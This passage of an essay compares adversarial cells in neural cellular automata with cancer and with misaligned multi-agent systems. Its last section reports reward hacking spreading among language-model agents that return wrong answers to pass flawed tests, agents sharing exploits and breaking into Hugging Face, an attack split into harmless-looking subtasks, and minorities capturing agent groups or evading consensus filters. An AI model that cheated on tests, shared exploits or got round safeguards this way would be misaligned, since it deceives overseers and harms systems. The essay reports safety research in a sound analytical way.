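where L(θ) is the classifier's loss without adversarial cells, L(θ, φ) is its loss on the original cells when adversarial cells run the rule φ, and λ determines how much resistance counts compared with normal performance. In practice, the two networks would take turns to learn.

The extra computation might be modest. The original classifier needed roughly 200,000 training steps, and the adversarial cells needed 2,000. Training a new adversary after every 10,000 classifier steps would add 40,000 steps, an increase of a fifth, though each new adversary would probably take longer to train as the classifier became harder to fool.

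The loss of performance could be a bigger drawback. Cells can resist false signals by responding less to all their neighbours, but they would then also correct themselves more slowly after one digit is swapped for another, and they might fail to agree on a label for more digits. A fair test would report both effects along with the share of digits flipped, and would use newly trained adversaries, since the classifier may have learned to resist only those it was trained against.

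### Checking signals or merging them

Randazzo and colleagues see a general trade-off behind these drawbacks. When small units join into a larger one, they merge their information, and this "informational fusion" makes it difficult to tell where a signal came from. A good design would have to check important messages while still letting units combine freely. The researchers suggest looking to biology for ways to balance the two, but don't propose a specific mechanism.

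An NCA cell merges its neighbours' states in a single step. The next cell reads only the updated state, with no record of what each neighbour contributed. Relayed reports in Bhandari and Vaidya's radio networks include such a record, but it grows with every relay, and a digit-classifying cell has just nine hidden channels for all its communication.

Without such a record, a cell in the long stroke of a 1 may be unable to distinguish a real change from an attack. If someone turns the 1 into a 7, the cell first receives signals from a few deviating neighbours, and an adversarial cell can produce the same signals. The classifier should accept the real change and reject the attack, but they differ in where the signals started, and the merged states no longer contain that information.

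## How far the comparison with cancer holds

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, co-wrote both the first study of adversarial cells and the takeover study. He has long argued that cancer is a breakdown in cooperation between cells. If he is right, a grid whose pattern a few cells can overturn might be a simple model of the disease. That depends on what cancer is and on which of several NCA effects is compared with it.

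### Cancer as a loss of shared goals

In Levin's account, a goal is a state that a system returns to after a disturbance, as a heated room returns to the temperature set on its thermostat. Single cells keep small quantities steady, such as their own chemistry, while the cells of an embryo work together to restore something much larger. *Collective intelligence* (McMillen and Levin, 2024) gives the example of tadpoles whose facial organs are in the wrong places. Many still become normal frogs, because the organs move along unusual routes until the face is right.

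On this view, cancer begins when cells lose contact with the signals that coordinate them and fall back on the behaviour of their single-celled ancestors. Moreddu and Levin (2025), in *Cancermorphic Computing Toward Multilevel Machine Intelligence*, describe this as a shrinking of scale, in which the cell still regulates itself but no longer helps maintain an organ, and the rest of the body becomes an environment to exploit.

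Two predictions follow from this account. Cells with undamaged genes should become cancer-like if the signals around them change, and cells carrying cancer-causing genes should form fewer tumours if those signals are right. Levin's group tested both predictions in embryos and tadpoles of the frog *Xenopus laevis*, and produced nearly all the tadpole evidence that follows.

### Instructor cells

Cells keep a voltage across their outer membrane, with the inside negative relative to the outside. In *Transmembrane potential of GlyCl-expressing instructor cells induces a neoplastic-like conversion of melanocytes* (2010), Blackiston, Adams and colleagues reduced this voltage, or "depolarised" the membrane, in a sparse population of cells scattered through the embryo. The drug ivermectin opens a chloride channel in these cells, and negatively charged chloride flows out, leaving the inside less negative.

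The cells that turned cancer-like were melanocytes, the pigment cells, rather than the depolarised cells themselves. The melanocytes multiplied too much, grew long branches and moved into tissues where they don't belong, including blood vessels and the brain. Blackiston and colleagues named the depolarised cells "instructor cells" because they changed the behaviour of another cell type at a distance. The treatment involved no carcinogen and no genetic damage.

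In *Discovering novel phenotypes with automatically inferred dynamic models* (Lobo, Lobikin and Levin, 2017), 97 per cent of 313 tadpoles converted after ivermectin, against 1 per cent of 258 controls. Depolarising only some of the instructor cells can also convert tadpoles. In *Selective depolarization of transmembrane potential alters muscle patterning and muscle cell localization*, Lobikin, Paré and colleagues gave embryos an extra-sensitive version of the channel in one tissue only, then a dose of ivermectin too low to affect the natural channels. This converted 83.3 per cent of 168 animals with the channel in muscle and 36.6 per cent of 164 with it in nerve tissue. With a channel that lets in sodium instead, 18 per cent converted, which suggests that the voltage matters rather than chloride itself.

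In all these experiments, each tadpole either converted completely or stayed normal. The pigment cells (melanocytes) within a tadpole must therefore be linked in some way. If each cell converted independently with a probability of 36.6 per cent, even a group of ten would all convert or all stay normal in only about 1 per cent of tadpoles.

To find out whether the link could be broken, Lobo and colleagues used a model of the signalling pathway that machine learning had fitted to 20 earlier experiments. The model consisted of 14 equations with random noise. They simulated 576 combinations of up to three treatments, 100 times each, and only one combination gave an intermediate result. When they applied it to 167 real embryos, 22 per cent converted partially, the first such animals in almost a decade of experiments. Another 24 per cent stayed normal and 54 per cent converted fully. The model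 had predicted 25 per cent normal and 75 per cent partial, so it correctly identified a treatment that causes partial conversion but did not predict any full conversions. Lobo and colleagues suggest that some of these might have been temporary.

The tadpole result clearly resembles the digits that one or two adversarial cells could flip, and *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Cellular Automata* cites the tadpole work for this reason. But the signals may travel differently. In an NCA, every influence passes from neighbour to neighbour. In the tadpoles, the conversion involves hormone-secreting cells of the pituitary gland, according to a dataset description on OmicsDI, a catalogue of biological data. A hormone in the bloodstream could reach all the melanocytes at once, and they would then behave the same way without signalling to one another. A global state perturbation would be a better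 model of that step than a few adversarial cells.

The phrase "loss of contact" also describes the mechanism poorly. McMillen and Levin describe the treatment as interrupting the signals that keep melanocytes healthy. But Blackiston and colleagues found that depolarisation raises serotonin levels outside the cells, and that the conversion depends on the serotonin transporter. The melanocytes seem to respond to a wrong signal rather than a missing one, so the instructor cells behave more like malicious nodes in a network than crashed ones.

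### Changing tumours from a distance

For the second prediction, Chernet and Levin (2014), in *Transmembrane voltage potential of somatic cells controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis at long-range*, used oncogenes, which are genes that promote cancer, to start tumours. They injected one cell of a 16-cell embryo with the genetic instructions for an oncogene, and a distant cell with the instructions for a channel that makes a cell's voltage more negative. The oncogenes alone produced tumour-like growths in up to half of the embryos.

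The distant channel reduced the number of embryos with growths by 29.4 per cent for one oncogene and by more than a third for another. For a third oncogene, KRAS, the researchers added chloride to the water instead, and the number fell by 37.5 per cent. The oncogene's protein was often clearly present where no growth had formed. If 50 embryos in 100 would have developed a growth, a reduction of a third still leaves about 33, so changing the voltage of distant tissue made growths less likely but did not prevent most of them.

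A later experiment is harder to reconcile with the idea that isolation causes cancer. Chernet, Fields and Levin (2015), in *Long-range gap junctional signaling controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis in Xenopus laevis embryos*, found that tumours became less common when they blocked gap junctions, the channels through which neighbouring cells exchange ions and small molecules directly. If isolation caused cancer, blocking them should have produced more tumours. Blocking the junctions on the side away from the oncogene lowered tumour incidence by 15.8 per cent, and blocking them on the oncogene's side lowered it by 6.6 per cent. Adding permanently open junctions in distant tissue or throughout the embryo raised it by 6.4 to 11.4 per cent. The tumours also remained in contact with the body, since a dye small enough to pass through gap junctions spread from them into normal tissue in all five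 embryos tested.

Other findings suggest instead that gap junctions restrain tumours. Chernet and colleagues cite mice that lacked one gap junction protein and developed 25 times as many spontaneous liver tumours, and note that most clinically relevant tumour cells make less of these proteins than normal. Communication between cells can evidently restrain a tumour or help it, depending on what passes through the junctions. This evidence fits the claim that cancer results from wrong signals better than the claim that it results from too few signals.

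Human evidence is mostly correlational. According to *Bioelectric Dysregulation in Cancer Initiation, Promotion, and Progression*, a 2022 review, normal breast cells have a voltage of about −60 millivolts and breast cancer cells from patients about −13. This doesn't establish whether the voltage change or the cancer came first. Blackiston and colleagues did see human melanocytes in culture respond much as those in tadpoles had, but changing shape in a dish is very different from forming a tumour in a patient.

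### Cancer as mutation and selection

In the standard account, which Deutscher, Hillen and Newby (2023) summarise in *A computational model for the cancer field effect*, cancer develops through many steps of genetic mutation. Cells acquire mutations by accident, and most of these have no effect on growth. A "driver" mutation lets a cell survive or divide better than its neighbours, so its descendants take up more of the tissue, and one of them may acquire the next driver. Progression to cancer usually takes several drivers. Which mutations help depends on conditions in the tissue, because a growing tumour has to survive obstacles such as a lack of oxygen, acidity and a poor blood supply.

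A simple model of this competition is the Moran process, in which one cell at a time divides and its offspring replaces another cell. If a mutant divides r times as fast as the N − 1 normal cells around it, the chance that its descendants eventually replace them all is, in the basic version,

ρ = (1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/rᴺ)

In a large tissue, a mutant that divides 10 per cent faster has about a 9 per cent chance of spreading. Most useful mutations therefore disappear by chance, but over many years and cells, some spread. The formula for this chance has no term for a pattern that the mutant is meant to produce.

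Deutscher and colleagues built a cellular automaton based on this account. A small neural network calculates how tobacco smoke, alcohol and a cell's age change the activity of ten genes that affect whether the cell divides, rests, specialises or dies. In their simulations of the tongue, the first tumour cell usually took decades to appear. By then it lay in a field of altered cells, mostly descended from several founders, and the number of distinct lineages fell as some came to dominate. Removing the tumour but not the field led to a quick recurrence.

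This account explains much that the loss of shared goals leaves vague, including why smoking causes cancer, why the disease takes so long to develop, and why tumours return or evolve resistance to treatment. But it doesn't readily explain tadpoles whose melanocytes invade other tissues without a mutation. The two accounts are compatible. In Chernet and Levin's experiments, an oncogene started the tumours and distant tissue influenced how many formed.

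It is also unclear how much of human cancer works like the disorder in the tadpoles. A researcher quoted in The Scientist's *An electrical switch for cancer* called the instructor cell "a really neat idea", but said that many tumours have other triggers and do not involve this mechanism. Transplanting converted melanocytes into untreated tadpoles would show how far the disorder depends on the surroundings. If the cells became normal again, they would differ in an important way from tumour cells that keep their mutations in any surroundings.

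### Three effects called cancer-like

NCA researchers have compared at least three different effects with cancer, and they correspond to different biological processes.

| Effect in an NCA | What has changed | Closest biological process |
|---|---|---|
| A minority of cells spreads and replaces the rest | The rule of a few cells | Expansion of a mutant lineage |
| The lizard grows without limit at negative k | The states of all cells, by the same operation | Overgrowth of a tissue under a body-wide signal |
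| Two patterns sprout growths where they meet | No rule; only the arrangement of cells | A developmental malformation, or conversion by wrong signals |

Spreading adversarial cells come closest to the standard account of cancer, because they pass their rule on to new cells and take space from their neighbours. However, a tumour's lineage begins with a normal cell and changes as it grows, whereas the adversarial rule is complete before the first adversarial cell enters the grid and stays the same throughout the takeover.

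When a reversed perturbation makes the pattern grow without limit, the same operation acts on every cell, as a hormone might, rather than on a minority. A goitre is therefore a better comparison than a tumour, because the thyroid gland can enlarge under continued hormonal stimulation without a mutant cell outcompeting the others. A goitre may shrink when the stimulus ends, and one could test whether the lizard does too by setting k back to zero after it has outgrown its outline. The trained perturbations were reversible, but they had left the lizard close to its normal size.

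The growths that Stovold tried to prevent with an identity channel arise between geckos whose cells all run the correct rule but are in an arrangement that never occurred in training. McMillen and Levin describe something similar in conjoined twins, which often have organs on the wrong side. A cell between the two bodies may receive conflicting information about whether it belongs to the left side of one twin or the right side of the other. This is not considered cancer, although the cells have normal genes and build the wrong structure. Of the three effects, the growths between geckos best fit Levin's claim that healthy cells can go wrong through their signals alone, and they occur without an adversary.

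### Where an adversarial cell differs from a tumour

An optimiser outside the grid produces an adversarial cell's rule, using the target picture and the original rule's weights. A tumour has nothing like this. Its cells change through selection, which favours whatever makes them leave more descendants, even if the resulting shape is useless or kills the body. Selection therefore rewards growth in a tumour, whereas Cavuoti and colleagues had to add growth to the training as a separate goal.

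The NCAs of Zhang and colleagues, each trained only to cover territory, are closer to a tumour in this respect. But they learn by gradient descent, which calculates a useful change to the weights, whereas mutations are random and mostly have no effect.

A parasite may be a better comparison for the adversarial cell. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Cellular Automata* lists viruses, bacteria and fungi that take over their hosts' machinery or behaviour, as well as cancer. Parasites evolve over many generations of similar hosts, much as an adversarial rule is trained on thousands of grids with the same original rule. A tumour normally starts afresh in each body and dies with it. Moreddu and Levin also distinguish cancer, an inevitable risk of being made of cooperating cells, from externally driven disorders such as parasitic infection. By that distinction, an adversarial cell that a researcher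 places in a finished lizard is closer to an infection.

Adversarial cells can also spread far more easily on a grid than abnormal cells can in a body. In their review *Neural cellular automata*, Hartl, Levin and Pio-Lopez (2025) point out that training mainly assesses the final picture and largely neglects energy, metabolism and other biological limits. An adversarial cell can send strong signals at every step without using anything up, and a large mass of such cells needs no blood supply. A standard NCA also has no cells that seek out and destroy others, whereas Chernet and Levin found white blood cells gathering around their tadpoles' tumours. The small number of adversarial cells that can hijack an NCA therefore doesn't indicate how many abnormal cells a body can tolerate.

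Some adversarial cells do the opposite of a tumour, like the ones that kept a decaying lizard intact. They are called adversarial because they work against the original rule, not because they harm the organism. They resemble the donor cells in a bone marrow transplant, which take over blood production from a patient's diseased marrow. Doctors usually destroy much of the old marrow first, just as the butterfly's own decay cleared the way for its adversarial cells.

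Pio-Lopez, Hartl and Levin (2025), in *Aging as a Loss of Goal-Directedness*, found a way to reverse decay without removing the old cells. They used simulated evolution to train NCAs to grow a pattern, with no reward for maintaining it. The finished patterns declined even without noise or damage, which the researchers interpret as ageing after the goal of development has been met. They suggest that degeneration and cancer follow when a body turns into a mere group of cells. But the tissue retained information about lost organs, and the right signals could restore them. Rejuvenation worked best when the signals were applied to both the affected cells and their neighbours. The model supports the claim that decline needs no damage, at least in an NCA trained this way, but the link from decline to cancer remains a hypothesis.

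### When normal neighbours win

The majority of cells can also influence the abnormal one. McMillen and Levin describe frog embryos in which researchers altered the voltage of very few cells so that they would form an eye in the wrong place. Sometimes these cells recruited unaltered neighbours, and together they built a lens of normal size. At other times the surrounding tissue suppressed them and no eye appeared.

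Group size can affect whether cells keep their identity or adopt that of their neighbours. In the neural crest, the embryonic tissue that gives rise to melanocytes, a single cell moved elsewhere in the body changes its gene expression to match its new neighbours, but a group of cells moved together keeps its original pattern. A cell in the middle of the group is surrounded by neighbours that reinforce its old identity. For the same reason, a compact block of adversarial cells might survive where a lone one would not, although Cavuoti and colleagues showed that a single cell can sometimes be enough.

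García-Morales, Manzanares and Mafe (2016), in *Weakly coupled map lattice models for multicellular patterning and collective normalization*, studied competition between normal and abnormal cells on a 159×159 grid with hand-written rules. Each cell has a state between 0 (normal) and 1 (abnormal), and the parameter κ sets how weakly it is coupled to its neighbours. In their first model, at the limit of strong coupling, a cell stays abnormal only if all nine cells in its 3×3 block are abnormal. One normal cell would therefore turn its whole block normal in one step and the entire grid normal in 79. At the limit of weak coupling, the rule is reversed, and one abnormal cell would convert the whole grid. In simulations that began with an even mixture, the abnormal state took over when κ was above about 4.9.

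Restoring communication cures the tissue in this model, but it can do harm in the second model, which uses rules like those of the Game of Life. The researchers placed a disordered patch of 25×25 cells, about 2.5 per cent of the grid, in normal surroundings. With κ at 1.9 or more, the patch disappeared, though the grid as a whole stayed slightly abnormal. With stronger coupling (lower κ), the patch could grow, and it grew most at a κ of 1. This agrees with the mixed evidence on gap junctions. Neither model was fitted to real cells, so they show only that the effect of stronger coupling depends on the rule the cells follow.

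In these models, an "abnormal" cell has an abnormal state but follows the same rule as every other cell, and its normal neighbours can pull it back to a normal state. They cannot repair an adversarial cell this way, because its weights stay different whatever state it is in. At best, they could hold it in a state where its rule produces harmless signals. Researchers could look for a way to do this by reversing the usual attack. They would freeze the adversarial rule and train a few helper cells, using a loss computed from the original picture. This would resemble attempts to treat tumours through their surroundings more closely than any NCA experiment so far has.

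### Computing modelled on cancer

Moreddu and Levin turn the comparison around and propose that engineers borrow from cancer. They match each of its abilities with a function that a computer system might need:

| In cancer | Proposed counterpart | Risk they name |
|---|---|---|
| Spread to distant organs | Tasks that move to other machines when a server fails | Tasks that multiply out of control |
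| Growth of new blood vessels | Borrowing power or bandwidth from other devices | Draining those devices |
| Hiding from the immune system | Security software that changes its appearance | Use by attackers |
| Mutation | Programs that alter themselves as conditions change | Instability |
| Reprogramming of nearby healthy cells | Subsystems that influence one another sideways | Unwanted effects on other subsystems |

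The last row describes what adversarial cells do. But the proposal contains no working system or experiment, and several of its counterparts already exist under other names. Moreddu and Levin cite networks that repair their own routes and drones that pass on tasks when their batteries run low. They argue that using cancer as a model would add changes made in response to the immediate situation. Showing that the new label brings any advantage would require a comparison with these existing methods.

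They also write that robots and computers cannot yet undergo anything like cancer, because their parts have no significant agendas of their own. By that standard, the hijacked lizard doesn't have cancer. Its cells have had only one training objective, the finished picture, so they have no older, single-celled way of life to return to when communication fails.

An NCA could be built to meet the condition. Each cell would carry an energy value e, gain a fixed amount g at each step, pay for the strength of the signals h in its hidden channels, and die if its energy ran out:

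eᵢ(t + 1) = eᵢ(t) + g − c · |hᵢ(t)|²

The experimenter would first train cells only to survive and divide, and then train them to grow a lizard together. Some cells would then be cut off from their neighbours' signals, without any change to their weights. If these cells went back to dividing at the lizard's expense, the experiment would reproduce the process that Levin describes. If they froze or died, losing contact would not be enough to produce it, even in cells that were first trained only to survive and divide.

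## How far the comparison with misaligned agents holds

The hijacked digit looks like a warning about any group of cooperating agents. The warning rests on three premises: members must act on one another's signals because none of them can do the joint task alone, they can't tell honest signals from misleading ones, and a misled member passes the error on. If all three hold, a few members with other goals can redirect the whole group even though every other member works as designed, and testing members individually won't reveal the danger.

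The digit experiment proves that such a group can exist, but the researchers put the adversarial cells there themselves, so it doesn't show how a member with other goals would get in. It also doesn't show whether more capable agents fit the premises.

### Where a misaligned part would come from

In *Embedded Agency*, an essay about agents that are made of parts and belong to the world they reason about, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) discuss how an agent's parts can come to work against each other. They call the problem of preventing this "subsystem alignment". For example, one part might form beliefs that another uses to judge how well it is doing. If the second part becomes much more capable, fooling the first may be easier for it than succeeding.

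An agent might come to contain misaligned parts in three ways. A part with a subgoal, such as building stairs, may pursue it at the expense of the house. A part told to do X may instead learn to convince the rest of the system that it is doing X. And a search through many programs may select one that pursues its own objective, because doing so happened to produce good results during the search. This last route is the most worrying because nobody has to design the misaligned part or even know that it exists.

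The argument shows that this is possible, but not how likely it is or how few misaligned parts could redirect the whole system. The digit attack provides evidence about how few are needed, but not about likelihood. Ordinary NCA training is also a search, but it can't make just one cell misaligned, because every cell runs the same weights.

Demski and Garrabrant also want designs that don't rely on an agent's parts being about equally powerful. The NCA attacks show what can happen when the parts are unequal, since only the adversarial rule learns. But the essay's most troubling case, a part that behaves well during testing and changes once it detects that the test is over, has no counterpart in these attacks. A cell has no model of a tester, or of its neighbours as things to persuade. Its "goal" of showing an eight exists only in the loss the researchers used to train it. The attacks are therefore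 not evidence about deception, but they do show that a group can be hijacked without it.

Some online posts about AI safety start from cancer instead. In one version, robots build other robots, and given enough time, one of them drifts from the common goal unnoticed and copies itself. Since evolution hasn't eliminated cancer, the argument goes, engineers won't eliminate this either. The conclusion holds only if copies inherit the fault and no check catches it. A factory could compare each robot's software with a master copy, which a body can't do with its cells. Cancer can also be controlled without being eliminated. In Harvard Gazette's *Harvard talk envisions path to containing cancer* (2018), the researcher Athena Aktipis describes several layers of "cheater detection" in the body and notes that elephants have twenty times as many copies of the tumour-suppressing gene TP53 as humans.

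*Superintelligence is cancer* tells a fable about bacteria that run short of food and consider creating a super-cell without the usual limits on size and energy use. The danger comes from the super-cell's growing power and doesn't depend on the other bacteria trusting its signals, so the digit attack doesn't support the fable.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Groups of language-model agents are a more direct test of the comparison. In *Cognitive Cells*, Ferreira (2026) treats small frozen language models as the cells of a larger system and cites NCAs as a forerunner. He also points out that a cell in a classical cellular automaton can do nothing useful alone, whereas a language model can already solve tasks. Experimenters therefore have to establish what each model in a group would have done by itself.

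*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code to get around the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent could still pass by returning the wrong answer that the test expected. This is reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

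When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent when the record contained only honest work.

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating could spread from one agent. Each agent saw the latest code of six others, and some of the networks were lattices, much like an NCA's grid. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents submitted honest code, and the other 191 were free to choose. On one problem, when the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of free agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. That is about 57 agents, far more than the planted cheater's six neighbours. Agents cheated in 44 per cent of cases when they had a cheating neighbour and in 2 per cent when they did not.

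This looks like the relayed influence in the digit, but relaying may not explain all of it. In a separate test, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, without seeing anyone cheat. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the other problem Vaid used in the networks, so vulnerability can depend on the task, even in the same kind of network.

The premise that the other members work as designed also fits agents less well. A hijacked original cell computes its rule correctly, while an agent that copies a cheat breaks a written instruction. In the first round of the team experiment, 33 per cent of the agents cheated even though the record was still empty and gave them no example to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling them that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. Behaviour also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in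 all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

A real incident is harder to interpret. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately on a cybersecurity evaluation shared exploits on an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) describes how the board's history carried goals from one evaluation to the next. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson (2026) quotes an agent that justified continuing with "peers doing it", but he notes that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. The board may therefore have gathered agents that were already misaligned more than it converted aligned ones.

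Anderson's general claim is that a group need not have the safety properties of its members. In his clearest example, which involves no persuasion, a hacking group had Claude split an attack into harmless-looking subtasks and passed them to other Claude agents. Each agent could accept its subtask without passing on an error, so a group of safe agents can be unsafe even when the argument's third premise is false.

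### Stubborn minorities

Other studies measure how many fixed members it takes to change a group. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, showed each agent the current opinions of all the others and asked it to choose between two positions. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the probability of choosing the first position mostly followed

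P(m) = ½ · [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

Here m is the balance of opinion, from −1 to 1, β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h is their own bias. Like the drawing in the digit classifier, the bias is a constant pull towards one answer. A majority can hold out against it only if β is above 1 and the bias is weak enough. When β is 2, for example, the bias must be weaker than about 0.27.

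In one test, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents to 50 ordinary ones. The ordinary agents changed sides and stayed there after the stubborn ones left. With another pair of opinions, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. Both groups of stubborn agents were large, although in some cases a minority of fewer than 10 per cent was enough.

Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, found instead that a group of agents could recover from an attack. In their groups of 12, agents decided whether to escalate or dismiss a borderline security alert and were rewarded for matching their partner. When two, four and five agents always dismissed the alert, the others' average probability of dismissing it was 61, 66 and 68 per cent respectively. In a test with six such agents, the average returned close to its earlier level after honest agents replaced them,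 whether the attack had lasted 5 rounds or 30.

The two results are compatible. A group can have a second stable state only if a small shift in its average opinion produces a larger shift in its members' next choices. In the response curve that Magistrali and Shani fitted, a shift of 1 produced a shift of at most 0.90, though the uncertainty range included values above 1. Whether shifts are amplified in this way may also distinguish the digits that recovered from the few that didn't.

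Network structure matters more for these agents than for cells, because a grid of cells has no highly connected hubs. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used choice probabilities extracted from four language models to simulate 10,000 agents that had already agreed on one of two words. In a network with a few hubs, the median minority needed to change the word was 3 per cent when it occupied the hubs, 16 per cent at random positions and 35 per cent at the least connected positions.

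The size of the minority needed also depends on the direction of the change. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found that in groups of agents based on a DeepSeek model, 3 per cent could replace one word with another, but reversing the change took over 63 per cent. Going through a third word sometimes lowered the minority needed, but fewer than a tenth of these detours reduced the total across both steps. In the digit classifier, it might likewise be easier to turn a 1 into an 8 by way of another digit.

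These percentages aren't comparable with the 1 per cent for digits, because the stubborn agents repeat one answer whatever the others do, whereas the adversarial cells send optimised signals. Someone with the weights of an open language model could try to optimise an agent's messages too, but these studies didn't, so they may understate what a minority of agents could do. Vaid's results suggest that the form of the signal may matter, since agents copied 48 of 84 cheats written by other agents but only 11 of 84 written by the experimenters.

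### Reasons, warnings and filters

Unlike a cell, a language-model agent can read an explanation, run a test or heed a warning. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), ideas that agents passed on by persuasion failed to spread to agents that had been explicitly warned about self-propagating ideas. In Vaid's networks, warnings from honest agents kept cheating at 12 per cent instead of 30. Warnings worked much less well when the record marked a cheat as accepted. In that case 82 per cent of warned agents cheated, compared with 20 per cent when the cheat had no label. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34 per cent of the agents that saw one cheated.

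Replacing the misled agent was more effective. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents cheated on a new problem in 70 per cent of cases, compared with 32 per cent for agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39 per cent. The influence was mostly in the conversation, and the model's weights never changed. In this respect, the misled agents resemble original cells persuaded by adversarial ones.

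Sharing reasons had mixed effects. In one of Magistrali and Shani's scenarios, three adversaries raised dismissal by 21 percentage points when honest agents' reasons were hidden, but did not raise it when the reasons were visible. In another, genuine explanations weakened the adversaries' effect but made agents more inclined to dismiss the alert even without an attack. The threshold for capture was three quarters of honest agents dismissing the alert for three rounds in a row. The group reached it 39 rounds sooner on average with genuine explanations than with random words in their place.

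A filter that discards extreme values, like the one LeBlanc and colleagues analysed, works without taking account of agents' reasons for proposing them. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) tested such a filter on 15 honest agents that had to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50 while malicious agents pushed towards the two ends. All the agents ran a small Llama model and saw everyone's previous proposals. In theory, a suitable algorithm can guarantee agreement with up to seven malicious agents. The prompted agents often failed to agree with far fewer, and at the settings in the table they reached agreement in only 70 to 90 per cent of trials with no malicious agents. Each figure comes from ten trials. Temperature controls how random a model's answers are.

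| Temperature | Malicious agents | Agreement without filter | Agreement with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 80% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 4 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 4 | 0% | 90% |

Part of this improvement has little to do with attackers. In another test without malicious agents, a filter that discarded the six highest and six lowest proposals raised agreement from 60 to 100 per cent. With 15 agents, that leaves about three central numbers. All the agents see nearly the same three, so they can agree much more easily.

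The malicious agents also didn't know about the filter. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a more sophisticated attacker could evade it by proposing values within the honest range. The task also suits the filter because whole numbers can be ranked and the highest and lowest discarded. The code that spread through Vaid's networks can't be ranked this way, so a defender there would have to judge what each submission does.
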